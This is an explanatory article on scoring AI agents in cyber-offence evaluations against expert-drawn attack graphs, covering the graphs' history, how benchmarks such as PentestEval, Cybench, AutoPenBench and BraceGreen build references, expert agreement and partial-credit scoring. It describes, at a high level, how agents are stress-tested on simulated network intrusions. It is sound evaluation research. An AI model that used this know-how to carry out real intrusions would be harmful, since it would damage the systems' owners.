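# Human expert attack graphs as a baseline for judging AI agents in cyber-offence evaluations

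## What is an attack graph, and why compare an AI agent with one drawn by experts?

An attack graph is a map of the ways an intruder could move through a computer network. Each point on the map is a situation the intruder might be in, such as controlling a particular server, and each arrow is an action that leads from one situation to another. Security researchers developed these maps in the late 1990s to show defenders how several small weaknesses can add up to one serious break-in. Researchers who measure how well AI systems can hack have since borrowed the idea. Security experts draw an attack graph of a test network or, more often, something simpler, such as a list of the steps along one known way in. An AI system then attacks the network, and the researchers compare what it did with what the experts drew. An attack graph used as the standard in this comparison is called a reference graph.

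The test usually takes one of two forms. A capture-the-flag task, or CTF, is a self-contained security puzzle in which the attacker must find a string of characters, called the flag, that the designers have hidden in the target system. A cyber range is a closed, simulated network built for training or testing, usually with several machines, so an attacker has to move from one to the next. The attacker in these tests is an agent, an AI model that works through a task by running tools and reading their results. A model alone only produces text, so developers surround it with software that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. This software is called a scaffold, or a harness in some sources.

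### One network, two routes

In an invented example, an attacker outside a company wants to read its customer database. On Route A, the attacker breaks into the company's public web server, finds login credentials left there, and uses them to open the database. On Route B, the attacker gets control of a staff member's workstation and reaches the database from there.

Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Incalmo*, tested AI agents on simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, and their definition of an attack graph fits this case directly:

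$$G = (S, A, S_o, S_g)$$

Here $S$ is the set of states the attacker can be in. $A \subseteq S \times S$ is the set of actions, each an ordered pair of the state before and the state after. $S_o$ is the set of states in which an attack can begin, and $S_g$ is the set of goal states. A successful path is a sequence of states $\pi = (s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_n)$ that starts in $S_o$, uses only actions in $A$ to move from each state to the next, and passes through every goal state, so that $S_g \subseteq \{s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_n\}$.

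For the invented company, write $o$ for being outside, $w$ for controlling the web server, $c$ for holding the credentials, $k$ for controlling the workstation and $d$ for reading the database. Then:

- $S = \{o, w, c, k, d\}$, with $S_o = \{o\}$ and $S_g = \{d\}$
- $A = \{(o,w), (w,c), (c,d), (o,k), (k,d)\}$

Route A is the path $(o, w, c, d)$ and Route B is $(o, k, d)$.

*A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs* (2023) restates an older definition, under which any path that ends in a goal state is an attack, so reaching one goal is enough. Singer and colleagues count a path as complete only if it reaches every goal. The two definitions are equivalent when a network has only one database. But one network in *Incalmo* is a replica of the network that intruders breached at the credit agency Equifax in 2017, and it has 48 databases, so an attacker must steal data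 from all 48 to complete a path.

An action in this notation is only a pair of states, so two different techniques for breaking into the web server are represented by the same arrow, $(o,w)$. Singer and colleagues restore this detail by attaching a sequence of commands to each action.

The five-state drawing also has no state for an attacker who controls both the web server and the workstation. A graph with a separate state for every combination that the two routes allow would need ten states. The number climbs steeply as a network gains machines, and Swiler and Phillips (1998), in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, warned that generating a node for every possible subset of machines would be impossible even for small systems. Anyone who draws an attack graph by hand therefore has to choose which situations to include.

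### Trees, routes, walkthroughs and checklists

Several other ways of writing down an attack look like attack graphs, and evaluators use some of them as baselines too.

An attack tree puts the attacker's goal at the top and breaks it down into ways of achieving it. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of opening a physical safe. A thief can pick the lock, cut the safe open or learn the combination, among other things, and learning the combination breaks down further. Some branches are alternatives (OR), while others are all required together (AND). For example, to overhear the combination, the thief has to be listening and get the owner to say it.

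Attack trees and attack graphs can look alike when drawn, but their nodes represent different things. *A Novel Approach for Attack Tree to Attack Graph Transformation* (2021) explains that the nodes of an attack tree are actions, while those of an attack graph are states of the system. To turn a tree into a graph, someone has to make each action an arrow and add the states that the arrows connect. These added states are the useful part for an evaluator, because an agent can get stuck in one. For example, it may hold the credentials but not yet have used them, and a tree of actions has no node for that.

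| Form | What it records of the invented company | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Attack graph | Five states, five actions, both routes | Combined footholds, unless the expert adds them |
| Attack tree | "Read the database", with a branch for each way of doing it | The situations in between |
| Single route | Outside, web server, credentials, database | Route B |
| Written walkthrough | The same route in prose, with exact instructions for each action | Route B, and other ways to carry out each action |
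| Checklist of milestones | "Web server taken", "credentials found", "database read" | What has to come before what, and what else would have worked |

In practice, an attack graph can be a single path. Jha, Sheyner and Wing, in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, describe an attack graph as a succinct representation of all the paths that end in the intruder's success, and some networks have only one. In *Incalmo*, Singer and colleagues made a reference graph by hand for each network they analysed, and they note that most of their networks have only one successful path. Calling a baseline a "graph" is therefore weak evidence that it contains alternative paths.

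### What defenders wanted from attack graphs

The survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) traces the term "attack graph" to Swiler and Phillips, who worked at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. They complained that the scanning tools of the day produced a "laundry list" of a machine's weak settings without showing how an intruder might use them to gain control of the system, or what two of them might do in combination. Swiler and Phillips proposed to generate a graph automatically from three inputs: a library of known attacks broken into small steps, a description of the network, and a profile of the attacker's skills and equipment. Each arrow carried a weight, either the chance that the step succeeds or its cost to the attacker. Finding the lowest-cost attack was then like finding the shortest route on a road map. An administrator could change the description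 of the network and run the search again to see whether the lowest cost had risen.

They also explained why a tree would not work. Engineers already had fault trees, which break an unwanted event down into its possible causes, but a fault tree cannot represent loops. An intruder may create a loop by starting on one machine, moving to two others, and returning to the first with higher privileges before going in another direction.

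Schneier attached costs to attack trees in a similar way. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches. In the safe example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a bribe of 20,000 dollars to somebody who knows the combination. If the owner paid that person enough to raise the bribe to 80,000 dollars, the cost of the attack would rise only to 60,000, because the thief would switch to threats. To make a tree, Schneier advised thinking of every attack, handing the tree to someone else to add more, and repeating the process, possibly for months. Schneier conceded that even then "there's always the chance that you forgot about an attack".

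People, usually red teams, continued to draw attack graphs by hand. Red teams are specialists who attack an organisation on its behalf to find weaknesses before real intruders do. *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs*, by Sheyner and Wing, reproduces a graph that a Sandia red team drew for an experiment by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The graph covered a whiteboard from floor to ceiling and wall to wall.

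In 2002 Oleg Sheyner and colleagues published a way to generate attack graphs automatically, in a paper reprinted in Longstaff and Wing (2004), *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*. Sheyner and colleagues wrote that drawing the graphs by hand was tedious, error-prone and impractical beyond about a hundred nodes. Their method used model checking, which tests whether a formal model of a system can ever break a given rule. They described a network as a set of states, with the intruder's possible actions as the moves between them, and stated a rule such as "the intruder never gets full control of this machine". The software then found every reachable state on a path to a violation. Those states and the moves between them form the attack graph. They proved that the graph is exhaustive (it covers every possible attack) and succinct (it contains only states that some successful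 attack passes through).

That guarantee holds only within the model. Their demonstration network had two target machines and four kinds of attack. The software found every way of combining those four, but it could not find a kind of attack that nobody had entered. A graph that experts draw by hand lacks even this limited proof, so its completeness depends on the experts.

The next obstacle was network size. *An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs* (Lippmann and Ingols, March 2005) found no system that had analysed a network of more than 20 machines. A few months later, *MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) presented a tool that could analyse thousands of machines in seconds once the data had been collected. It replaced state exploration with 24 logical rules of the form "if this program has this flaw and the attacker can reach it over the network, the attacker can run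 code on that machine". The inputs came largely from scanners and public databases of flaws. On a real network with hundreds of users, MulVAL detected that software flaws allowed a forbidden kind of access, and the administrators took steps to fix the problem.

Few (2021), in *Trial of attack graphs for analysing the cybersecurity of industrial control systems*, reported on a more recent exercise by Ofgem, the energy regulator in Great Britain. Two consultants spent an estimated 200 hours modelling part of a gas and electricity operator's control system. Their model contained 250 objects and 580 relationships between them. A commercial tool then generated an attack graph from the model and searched the graph for paths.

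The tool found no easy way in, but it identified two steps that the most exploitable paths depended on. It estimated that making both steps harder would multiply the time an experienced tester needed to break in by 4.5, whereas repairing flaws elsewhere would barely change that time. The operator already knew about these paths, but not that they were the weakest. The people involved largely ignored the predicted times themselves and looked only at how they changed. Few was cautious about the method in general, and warned that someone could adjust a model's contents until it gave the risk assessment they wanted. Few also observed that attack graphs have no standard format, which still makes them harder to compare.

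In all of this work, the analyst examines the network, assuming an attacker of a given skill and asking which weaknesses to fix. In an evaluation of an AI agent, the attacker's skill is the unknown. Evaluators put weaknesses in the network on purpose and keep it unchanged so they can test the agent against it.

### What a pass or fail leaves out

The simplest way to score an agent is to check whether it reached the goal. This takes little effort and is hard to dispute, but the result leaves out most of what happened during the run.

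Suppose one agent never finds a way into the invented company's web server, while another takes over the server, finds the credentials, and then fails to log in to the database with them. Both fail, although the second was one step from the end. On larger networks, failed agents can differ far more in how far they get. Singer and colleagues count 246 tasks between the start of their Equifax replica and possession of all its data, where a task is a sequence of commands that brings the attacker to a new state. A pass can be just as uninformative. In their main measure, an agent succeeds if it acquires any one critical asset, so an agent that copies one of 48 databases scores the same as one that copies them all. For this reason, they also report the share of assets captured.

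A reference also shows where an agent stopped. An agent that picks the right target but fails to break in has a different weakness from one that spends its whole run on machines that lead nowhere, and fixing the second may take much more than better tools. Singer and colleagues built their references to tell these cases apart, and found many cases of both. Such results can mislead, though, because, as they point out, an attack that fails on one machine also keeps the agent from discovering the weaknesses behind it. If an agent never gets past the web server, the run provides no evidence about whether it could have used the credentials.

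The hardest thing to get from a pass or fail is how an agent's choices compare with a professional's. Singer and colleagues describe expert red teams as working in a loop: decide on a task, carry it out, update what is known, decide again. A flag at the end of a run cannot distinguish an agent that works in this way from one that tries everything until something gives. With a reference graph, an evaluator can take each state the agent reached and check whether its next action was one of the arrows leading out. (How to decide that a messy real command matches a tidy arrow is a problem in its own right.)

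This last comparison needs care because the person who draws the reference graph usually knows the network already, often because they built it. A professional without that knowledge will also try routes that fail. Even successful attacks normally include detours. In one run that Singer and colleagues describe in detail, their system took over a web server that gave it no way further into the network, then tried the other web server and reached the databases. An expert graph shows what works on a network, but it is weaker evidence of what an expert new to that network would have done. An agent that strays from the graph has therefore not necessarily done worse than a person would.

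### Which stage gets cheaper

Another reason for evaluators to look inside a run is that defenders can't tell from the score alone what to change. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, written for Google DeepMind, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that does well on a CTF about taking software apart to see how it works. The score doesn't show whether a company's security team should buy protection against that technique or rewrite its plans for handling incidents.

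Rodriguez and colleagues start from the cost of an attack, which includes time, labour, expert knowledge and the difficulty of repeating the attack on many targets. They divide an attack into the seven stages of a model by the defence company Lockheed Martin, which run from reconnaissance (studying the target) through exploitation (using a weakness to get in) to carrying out the attacker's goal. Some stages have always been costly. Finding a flaw that nobody else knows about can take specialists months, which has kept many would-be attackers out. The researchers argue that the main danger from advanced AI in this field is a collapse in the cost of such a stage. They propose to track costs much as economists track inflation, by measuring the cost of a representative "basket" of attacks again as models improve. The stages to watch are the bottlenecks, where attackers have the most trouble and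 defenders have the best chance of stopping them.

Some made-up numbers for the invented company show why it matters which step an AI agent speeds up. Suppose a skilled person needs 10 hours to break into the web server, 2 to find the credentials and 1 to get into the database, so Route A takes 13 hours. Route B takes 21 hours, 20 for the workstation and 1 for the database. An attacker in a hurry chooses Route A. If an AI agent finds the credentials instantly, the quickest attack drops from 13 hours to 11, which makes little difference. If the agent instead cuts the workstation step from 20 hours to 4, Route B takes 5 hours and the attacker switches to it, while the company's defenders have been guarding the web server. An evaluation that recorded only whether the agent read the database would give the same result in both cases.

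To measure the stages, Rodriguez and colleagues had 50 new challenges made, many of which isolate one skill. They scored each as a CTF. The agent could run 30 commands, and succeeded if the flag appeared anywhere in a command, its output or the model's own text. Each challenge on finding and exploiting flaws was limited to a single service or machine, partly so that an agent could not get round the problem by other means, such as stolen credentials. This measures one skill cleanly, but on the invented network stolen credentials are Route A, and much of an attacker's ability lies in noticing that kind of opening. Their network simulations span several machines and so allow for such routes, but a flag at the end of a long simulation again gives only a pass or fail. A reference graph lets evaluators keep the stages joined together and still see each of them.

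An attack graph drawn by experts doesn't show how long each step takes. It shows that the workstation leads to the database, and an agent's log can show that the agent got through, but judging whether the agent saved time requires knowing how long the step takes without it. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore want evaluations to measure, among other things, the time an AI model takes on a stage against a baseline such as human performance. Getting a human baseline requires timing people on the same network.

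## How do experts build a reference, and how far do they agree?

Experts may well disagree about what belongs in a reference. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to keep a single person's habits out of it. The benchmark measures how well language models do penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Five experts built 12 vulnerable web systems for the benchmark and worked out the answers. The baseline for each system is a single route plus expert answers for the separate stages of the attack, which is less than a full attack graph.

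### Three testers, one answer

Two of the five experts, both certified penetration testers, designed the targets. They started from real break-ins described in news coverage and public testing reports, rebuilt the vulnerable software, and carried out each attack to confirm that it worked. The attack routes are short. On one target, for example, the attacker forges an administrator's login token, uses it to run code on the server, and opens a remote command line. Another target has a flaw with no public documentation, to imitate an unknown threat.

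The other three experts then attacked every target independently and were not allowed to communicate. Each had more than three years in the industry or a strong record in international CTFs. They worked from the same written task descriptions that the models would later receive, and each kept going until an attack succeeded.

A panel of five experts then reviewed the solutions and ran them again. The team merged solutions that overlapped and discussed the ones that differed. If solutions still conflicted, all five voted and the majority won.

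Rerunning every solution gives good evidence that the reference works, but the procedure is weaker at finding alternative routes because each tester stopped after one success. If all three testers had attacked the invented company by Route A, through the web server, the reference would have no Route B, and nothing the panel reviewed would have pointed to it. A vote makes sense for choosing the most promising of several weaknesses, but it is an odd way to settle some other differences, because a route that works still works even if four out of five people prefer another.

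### What the agreement figures measure

Before merging the answers, Yang and colleagues measured how closely the three testers agreed. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which *CTI-HAL* (2025), a dataset of annotated reports on cyber threats, defines as

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between annotators and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means the annotators always agree, 0 means they agree only as much as chance would predict, and a negative value means they agree less than that.

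Correcting for chance can matter a great deal. Suppose two experts each mark 100 weaknesses as usable or not, and they agree on 90. If they agree on "usable" for 45 and "not usable" for 45, chance would make them disagree about half the time, and alpha is about 0.80. If all 90 agreements are on "not usable", and only one expert says "usable" in each of the other 10 cases, raw agreement is still 90%, but alpha is about −0.05 because the experts never agreed that a weakness was usable.

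*DRBENCHER* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, had a milder version of this problem. Pairs of annotators checked its questions for errors and disagreed on 38 of 159. In biochemistry, alpha was only 0.10. Errors were fairly rare, so a few borderline judgments could change that figure a lot.

In the stage Yang and colleagues call weakness gathering, each tester lists the weaknesses that might affect the target. They measure disagreement between two lists by Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the share of the combined entries that appear on both. If one tester lists weaknesses 1, 2 and 3 and another lists 2, 3 and 4, they share two of four entries, so the distance is 0.5. Alpha for this stage was 0.86. Because a Jaccard distance can't exceed 1, the standard formula for alpha implies that two testers' lists must have shared at least 86% of their combined entries on average.

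The experts agreed very closely for people working alone, probably in part because much of the task is looking things up. Of the 291 weaknesses in the benchmark, 208 have an entry in the public catalogue of known software flaws, and three competent people who search it for the same product should find mostly the same entries.

For attack decision-making, the testers scored each candidate weakness as the next thing to try, from 0 (irrelevant) to 4 (highly promising). Alpha was 0.98. This version of alpha accounts for the order of the scores, so a 4 against a 3 counts as a smaller disagreement than a 4 against a 0. For the remaining stages, Yang and colleagues report only that every alpha was above 0.85.

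The testers were scoring the same weaknesses in the same situation, so the 0.98 figure shows that they ranked a given set of options alike, not that they would have found the same options or taken the same route from the start.

An ordered measure can also be high when people disagree about the top of the list but agree on what is useless. Yang and colleagues found this problem in the models' rankings. On one target, Qwen-Plus had a rank correlation of 0.976 with the experts, although it gave top priority to only one of the three weaknesses that the experts put first. They therefore multiplied each model's rank correlation by the overlap between its top choices and the experts'. They don't report how far the testers' own top choices overlapped, which is a gap because an attacker acts on the top of the list.

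Other groups of security annotators have agreed less. In *CTI2TTP* (2026), pairs of annotators labelled sentences in threat reports with the attack techniques they described. Their agreement before disputes were resolved was 0.76 on Cohen's kappa, a related measure. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but 0.98 is clearly unusual.

### What three people can't establish

High agreement among experts shows that the task descriptions are clear and that the answers aren't one person's quirks. The answers may still be incomplete, because experts can agree perfectly and all overlook the same route. Testers with similar training and tools are likely to overlook similar things.

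Having another expert check the reference helps a little. *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) covers a related task, rating how well models understand the malicious inputs that attackers send to websites. Three security annotators reached a consensus after two rounds of calibration, and a fourth expert then independently checked all 200 entries, with a kappa of 0.82. This check helps guard against mistakes that the three annotators talked each other into, but it doesn't look for missing entries.

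Yang and colleagues concede that even five experts may have missed some attack paths, but they defend their reference by pointing out that no model produced a valid strategy that the experts lacked. This offers limited reassurance because the models were not good attackers. The best fully automated systems in their test completed 31% of runs, and the newest of the nine models dates from August 2025. A stronger agent might find routes that these models could not.

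### How the models compared with the experts

At each stage, the models received the experts' answer to the previous stage, so an early mistake could not affect later results. Yang and colleagues used standard scanning tools to collect basic information about the target and did not score that stage. The results for the other five stages follow.

| Stage | How a model scores | Experts' alpha | Average of nine models | Best model |
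|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness gathering | Overlap with the experts' list | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.41 (Claude 3.7) |
| Weakness filtering | Overlap with the experts' selection | No separate figure | 0.55 | 0.78 (Claude 3.7) |
| Attack decision-making | Rank correlation times overlap of top choices | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.34 (Qwen-Max) |
| Exploit generation | Share of attack programs or commands that work | No separate figure | 0.26 | 0.44 (Qwen-Max) |
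| Exploit revision | Share of broken programs or commands that the model repairs | No separate figure | About 0.6 | 0.81 (gpt-oss-120b) |

In the last two stages, the score hardly depended on the experts' opinions because the model's code either ran or failed. A generated exploit had to achieve its intended effect, but a repaired one only had to run without syntax errors.

The models scored low on weakness gathering because they missed some weaknesses on the experts' list and added others that weren't on it. On average, they found 45% of the weaknesses on the experts' list, and only 39% of those they listed were on it. In filtering, about half of the errors involved version numbers. Models would misread a range written in mathematical symbols but read the same range correctly when it was written in words.

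Attack decision-making is the stage most like choosing an arrow on an attack graph, and the models did worst there. Ranking the weaknesses by standard severity scores, without a language model, scored 0.245, about the same as the average model. Yang and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that the models assessed each weakness separately and did not account for one having to come before another. When the researchers gave the models the goal of the next step in the experts' route, the average score doubled to 0.50.

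Yang and colleagues also tested whether the experts' answers would help an attacker. They built a simple pipeline that takes GPT-4o through the stages in order, and it completed 31% of its runs. When the experts' list of weaknesses replaced the model's own, the pipeline completed 50%. Adding the experts' filtering raised this to 53%, and adding their priorities raised it to 67%.

This arguably supports the reference better than the alphas do, because it shows that the answers help an attacker get through. The test is slightly circular, though, because a run counted as a success when it reached the final step of the experts' own route. The test could therefore show that the route works, but not that it was the only one or the best.

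### Drawing a graph from a log

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, asked experts for a different kind of reference, attack graphs drawn from the logs of an AI agent's attacks. They used these graphs to check G-CTR, their method in which a language model draws an attack graph from the same logs. Most of the team works at Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that sells AI models for security work. One of the five models compared, alias0, is its own, so the company has a commercial interest in a good result.

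The five logs came from exercises on real websites with confirmed vulnerabilities and ranged from 47 to 358 messages. Two hired professionals replayed the logs and went through them message by message, recording each step, what it required and what it led to. Each node in their graphs has a name, a short description, the number of the message it came from, and a mark showing whether it represents a vulnerability. The finished graphs had 7 to 14 nodes.

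The models' graphs had between 4 and 14 nodes. In 24 of 25 cases, the model identified the exercise's main vulnerability. GPT-4o missed it once: it noted that part of a website was vulnerable but didn't work out how. The models were less reliable at deciding which nodes to mark as vulnerable. In the longest exercise, two of them marked four nodes where the experts had marked two, and some of the nodes Claude Sonnet 4 marked were parts of the agent's report rather than weaknesses in the website.

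The headline result is that the models' graphs matched 70–90% of the experts' nodes. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues give no formula for this figure and no rule for deciding when two nodes match. Their fullest description is that the models identified 70–90% of the "key nodes" that the experts had found. Taken literally, that is

$$\text{node match} = \frac{\text{key expert nodes that also appear in the model's graph}}{\text{all key expert nodes}}$$

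The range must depend heavily on which nodes count as "key". In one exercise the experts drew nine nodes, while GPT-4o drew four, Grok 4 five and o3 six. Even if every node a model drew matched a different expert node, the match would be only 44% for GPT-4o, 56% for Grok 4 and 67% for o3. So either the range leaves out nodes that somebody judged unimportant, or it is an average that hides some poor graphs.

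The choice of settings may also have inflated the result. The software limits the number of nodes according to the length of the log. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that asking for 6 to 15 nodes, with at most four of them vulnerable, gave the most faithful graphs across the five exercises. They measured the match on the same five exercises, so a new log could well produce a lower figure.

They also report no measure of agreement between the two professionals and describe one of the graphs as the work of a single expert. This makes the 70–90% figure hard to interpret. A model that matches 80% of an expert's nodes is doing as well as a person if two experts working separately would share only 80% of their nodes, but it is well behind if they would share 98%.

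The saving in time is much clearer. The experts took 30 to 90 minutes per graph and the models took 9 to 56 seconds, which made the models 60 to 245 times faster. At an assumed wage of 45 dollars an hour, an expert's graph cost 22.50 to 67.50 dollars, while a model's cost 5 to 64 cents. These figures leave out the time a person would have to spend checking a model's graph before using it as a standard.

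### What happened and what could have happened

The experts in this study recorded what one agent had done, whereas a map made before an attack shows the possible ways into a network. Their graphs include searches for background information, failed attempts and the writing of the final report, none of which would appear in such a map. The graphs can't include routes the agent never tried, because its log has no record of them.

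Suppose an agent attacks the invented company, scans the staff workstation without result, and then reaches the database by Route A. A graph drawn from its log would show the scan, the web server, the credentials and the database. The scan would be the only trace of Route B and would seem to lead nowhere, although a better attacker could have used that route. A graph of what could happen would include both routes but not the scan.

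A graph drawn from a log is a good way to see what happened in a long run, and two such graphs could show how two agents' attacks differed. The graph is nearly useless as a standard for judging the agent that produced the log, because that agent will always match its own history. It could serve as a standard for other agents, but it records only one attacker's route, so it includes that attacker's detours and omits any routes that attacker missed.

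### Can a model's graph replace an expert's?

The match between models and experts therefore measures how well a model summarises a log, not whether it can work out the ways into a network.

Even as a summary, a graph can match most of the nodes and still omit important information. The invented company's full graph has five states. A model that drew only Route A would include four of them. That 80% match is well within the reported range, but the model's graph would miss half of the successful routes. Counting nodes also ignores the arrows, so a graph that contained every state in the wrong order could still score 100%.

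In the longest exercise, Grok 4 drew 13 nodes in a single line. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues rated this graph as comprehensive, but they added that an attack graph should represent an exercise conceptually, without copying every step, and called it "debatable" whether a single path does that accurately.

In four of the five expert graphs, the nodes marked as vulnerable all lie along one route, so a single path isn't wrong in itself. It becomes a problem when a model puts failed attempts on that path. In the invented example, the path would run from the workstation scan to the web server, as if the scan were a necessary step. An evaluator who used this graph as a reference would mark down a second agent for going straight to the web server, even though that is the better attack.

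A reference also has to stay the same from one test to the next, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues note that a language model draws a different graph each time. An evaluator could keep one version, but choosing it would again require someone who knows the network. The models in their comparison all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may draw better graphs, but they still won't be able to recover a route that isn't in the log.

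*GARAGE* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a model can map what could happen. Eight models each drew attack graphs for four cases of vehicle hacking, ten times per case, for a total of 320 runs. They could consult a collection of attacks on other vehicles but had no direct information about attacks on the target, so they had no log to summarise. The researchers judged the graphs by comparing them with graphs people had made by hand. Results varied between models and between cases. The quality of a graph depended on whether the collection held attacks that carried over to the new vehicle and whether the model could combine them into a path that would work.

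## How is an agent's run matched to the reference and scored?

Suppose two agents attack the invented company. Agent 1 follows Route B, taking over the staff workstation and reading the database. Agent 2 takes over the web server and finds the stored credentials, but never gets into the database. The scoring rule determines which agent did better.

A reference that contains only Route A might give a point for each of the three states after the start: the web server, the credentials and the database. Agent 1 reached only the database, so it would score 1 out of 3. Agent 2 reached the web server and the credentials, so it would score 2 out of 3 and rank above Agent 1, even though only Agent 1 got the customer data.

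If the evaluator accepts either route, the order reverses. Let $V$ be the set of states the agent reached, and $R$ the set of states after the start on an accepted route. The agent's score is its best match with any one route:

$$\text{score} = \max_R \frac{|V \cap R|}{|R|}$$

Route B has two states after the start, the workstation and the database, and Agent 1 reached both. Agent 2's best score is still 2 out of 3, on Route A.

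| Scoring rule | Agent 1 (database by Route B) | Agent 2 (stops at the credentials) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reached or not | 1 | 0 |
| Route A only | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Better of the two routes | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| All four states in one checklist | 2/4 | 2/4 |

Adding the workstation to the Route A checklist doesn't fix the problem. The agents then tie, because Agent 1 loses points for two states it didn't need to visit. Accepting both routes works only if an expert has drawn both, and a route missing from the graph is harder to score.

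A similar reversal occurred in real results. Shao, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, ran models on 50 CTF challenges and counted the flags. They also used a model judge, a language model that grades another model's work. The judge compared a summary of each run with a summary of one expert write-up and graded six qualities, including how thoroughly the agent studied the target and how efficiently it worked. The average grade is the CTF Competency Index.

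Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 32 challenges and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 24, but Pro scored higher on the index. Shao and colleagues took this as a sign that Pro's reasoning was more structured and closer to a human's. That may be right, but the index alone isn't enough to confirm it, because each challenge has only one write-up and an agent could also lose marks for finding a different solution that works.

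### Flags, set questions and checkpoints

Two benchmarks from 2024 show the main ways of giving partial credit. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges from professional-level competitions. In the basic test, an agent gets credit only for finding the flag. Many challenges were too hard for the models of the time, so Zhang and colleagues also broke each challenge into a series of questions with set answers, such as which file contains the login details. Software can check these answers against a key, so this method needs no judge.

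The questions give the agent a lot of help, however. In one example, GPT-4o failed to name the file that contained a flaw. The next question named the file, and GPT-4o answered that question and the rest correctly, for a score of 4 out of 5. That score doesn't mean it would have got four-fifths of the way by itself.

A different model came first on each of the benchmark's three measures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the most challenges without the questions (17.5%), and GPT-4o found the most flags with them (also 17.5%). OpenAI's o1-preview answered the largest share of the questions (46.8%), although it solved only 10% of the challenges unaided.

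These scores are now out of date. Anthropic (2026) reported a 100% success rate on Cybench for its model Claude Mythos Preview, with ten attempts per challenge. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that models now take only months to master tests that were meant to stay difficult for years.

Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues (2024), in *AutoPenBench*, gave no hints during the run and checked the agent's log afterwards. They divided each of 33 tasks into checkpoints, which they called command milestones. A typical milestone is finding the login details for a machine. The score, called the progress rate, is

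$$\text{progress rate} = \frac{\text{command milestones reached}}{\text{all command milestones for the task}}$$

GPT-4o, the judge, received the log and one milestone at a time, and had to identify the command that achieved the milestone, if there was one. Gioacchini and colleagues wrote the milestones in general terms so that an agent could use different tools, although one sample milestone names a particular scanner. Their autonomous agent completed 21% of the tasks. On the tasks it failed, it reached 39% of the milestones on average.

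In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent benchmark that takes its checkpoints from public write-ups of ten practice machines, each with a single known route. They warn that a write-up may describe only one of several working routes, and they recommend a separate series of checkpoints for each route. Agent 1 would then get its full score.

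Evaluators have also loosened the checklist in other ways. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) lists eleven milestones, some of which an agent can pursue in parallel. For example, it can look for other machines while seeking higher privileges on the one it controls. The researchers compared each run with the known solution by hand.

In *CTFExplorer*, Rani, Milner and colleagues (2026) used a model judge to mark each stage of an attack as covered, partly covered or not covered. In one mode, they also asked the agent which earlier finding had made its current step possible, and used the answers to build a graph of its reasoning. The graph records links that a checklist leaves out, but these links are the agent's own account of its reasoning, and asking for them may change how the agent works.

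### Rubric trees

A professional tester who reaches the database but crashes the customer's web server has done a bad job, and a list of attack steps won't show that. *PentestJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2025) therefore grades how an agent behaved as well as what it achieved. Its baseline is a tree-shaped rubric that divides the whole test into smaller and smaller requirements until each one is a yes-or-no question. Some questions cover objectives, such as gaining control of a certain account. Others cover stealth, staying within the agreed limits, or whether the agent tried several techniques before giving up.

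Each question scores 1 or 0. The score of a branch is the weighted average of the items below it:

$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

For the invented company, an evaluator might give "reads the database" a weight of 3, and "causes no outage" and "repeats no scans" a weight of 1 each. An agent that reads the database without repeating scans but crashes the web server scores $(3 + 0 + 1)/5 = 0.8$. With equal weights, it would score 0.67. Caldwell and colleagues let the rubric's designer choose the weights, while some evaluators weight each step by how long an expert needs to complete it.

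A rubric tree has no arrows, so it doesn't record which step made another possible. This can make it fairer to an agent that takes an unexpected route. Agent 1 would get full credit for reading the database by any route, as long as the rubric didn't also require it to take over the web server.

### How BraceGreen turns write-ups into graphs

In *Towards Knowledge Graph-Grounded Evaluation of Agentic LLMs on Cybersecurity Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, Schlör, Bohn and colleagues (2026) matched an agent's choices to a graph one step at a time. Their system, BraceGreen, covers seven practice machines from VulnHub, a site that distributes deliberately vulnerable systems. They turned public write-ups of the solutions into graphs with 13 to 20 steps each, 112 steps in total.

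The main nodes of these graphs are objectives, such as finding out which services a machine runs, rather than states of the system. Each step has a label from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. It also has a documented command, its expected result and, often, other commands that would produce the same result. Links also show which earlier results the step requires.

On one machine, Victim1, the attacker finds a recording of wireless network traffic, recovers a password from it and logs in. The graph links the login to the recovered password. A later step, starting a program the attacker has uploaded, depends on three earlier results: a writable folder, the uploaded program, and a connection ready to receive the program's signal. Typing the password is an optional step because some login methods supply it automatically.

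The graph can also mark a valid tool as a poor choice in a particular situation. For example, one alternative on Victim1 is a tool that finds files by guessing their names. It isn't much use there because the server already lists its files and the tool wouldn't guess the recording's name.

The write-ups were too incomplete to use as references. Some writers had skipped steps that seemed obvious to them, and others had described a strategy without giving the commands. Schlör and colleagues filled the gaps, ran every command on the live machines, and confirmed that each documented route led to the flag. This took about two to three hours per machine.

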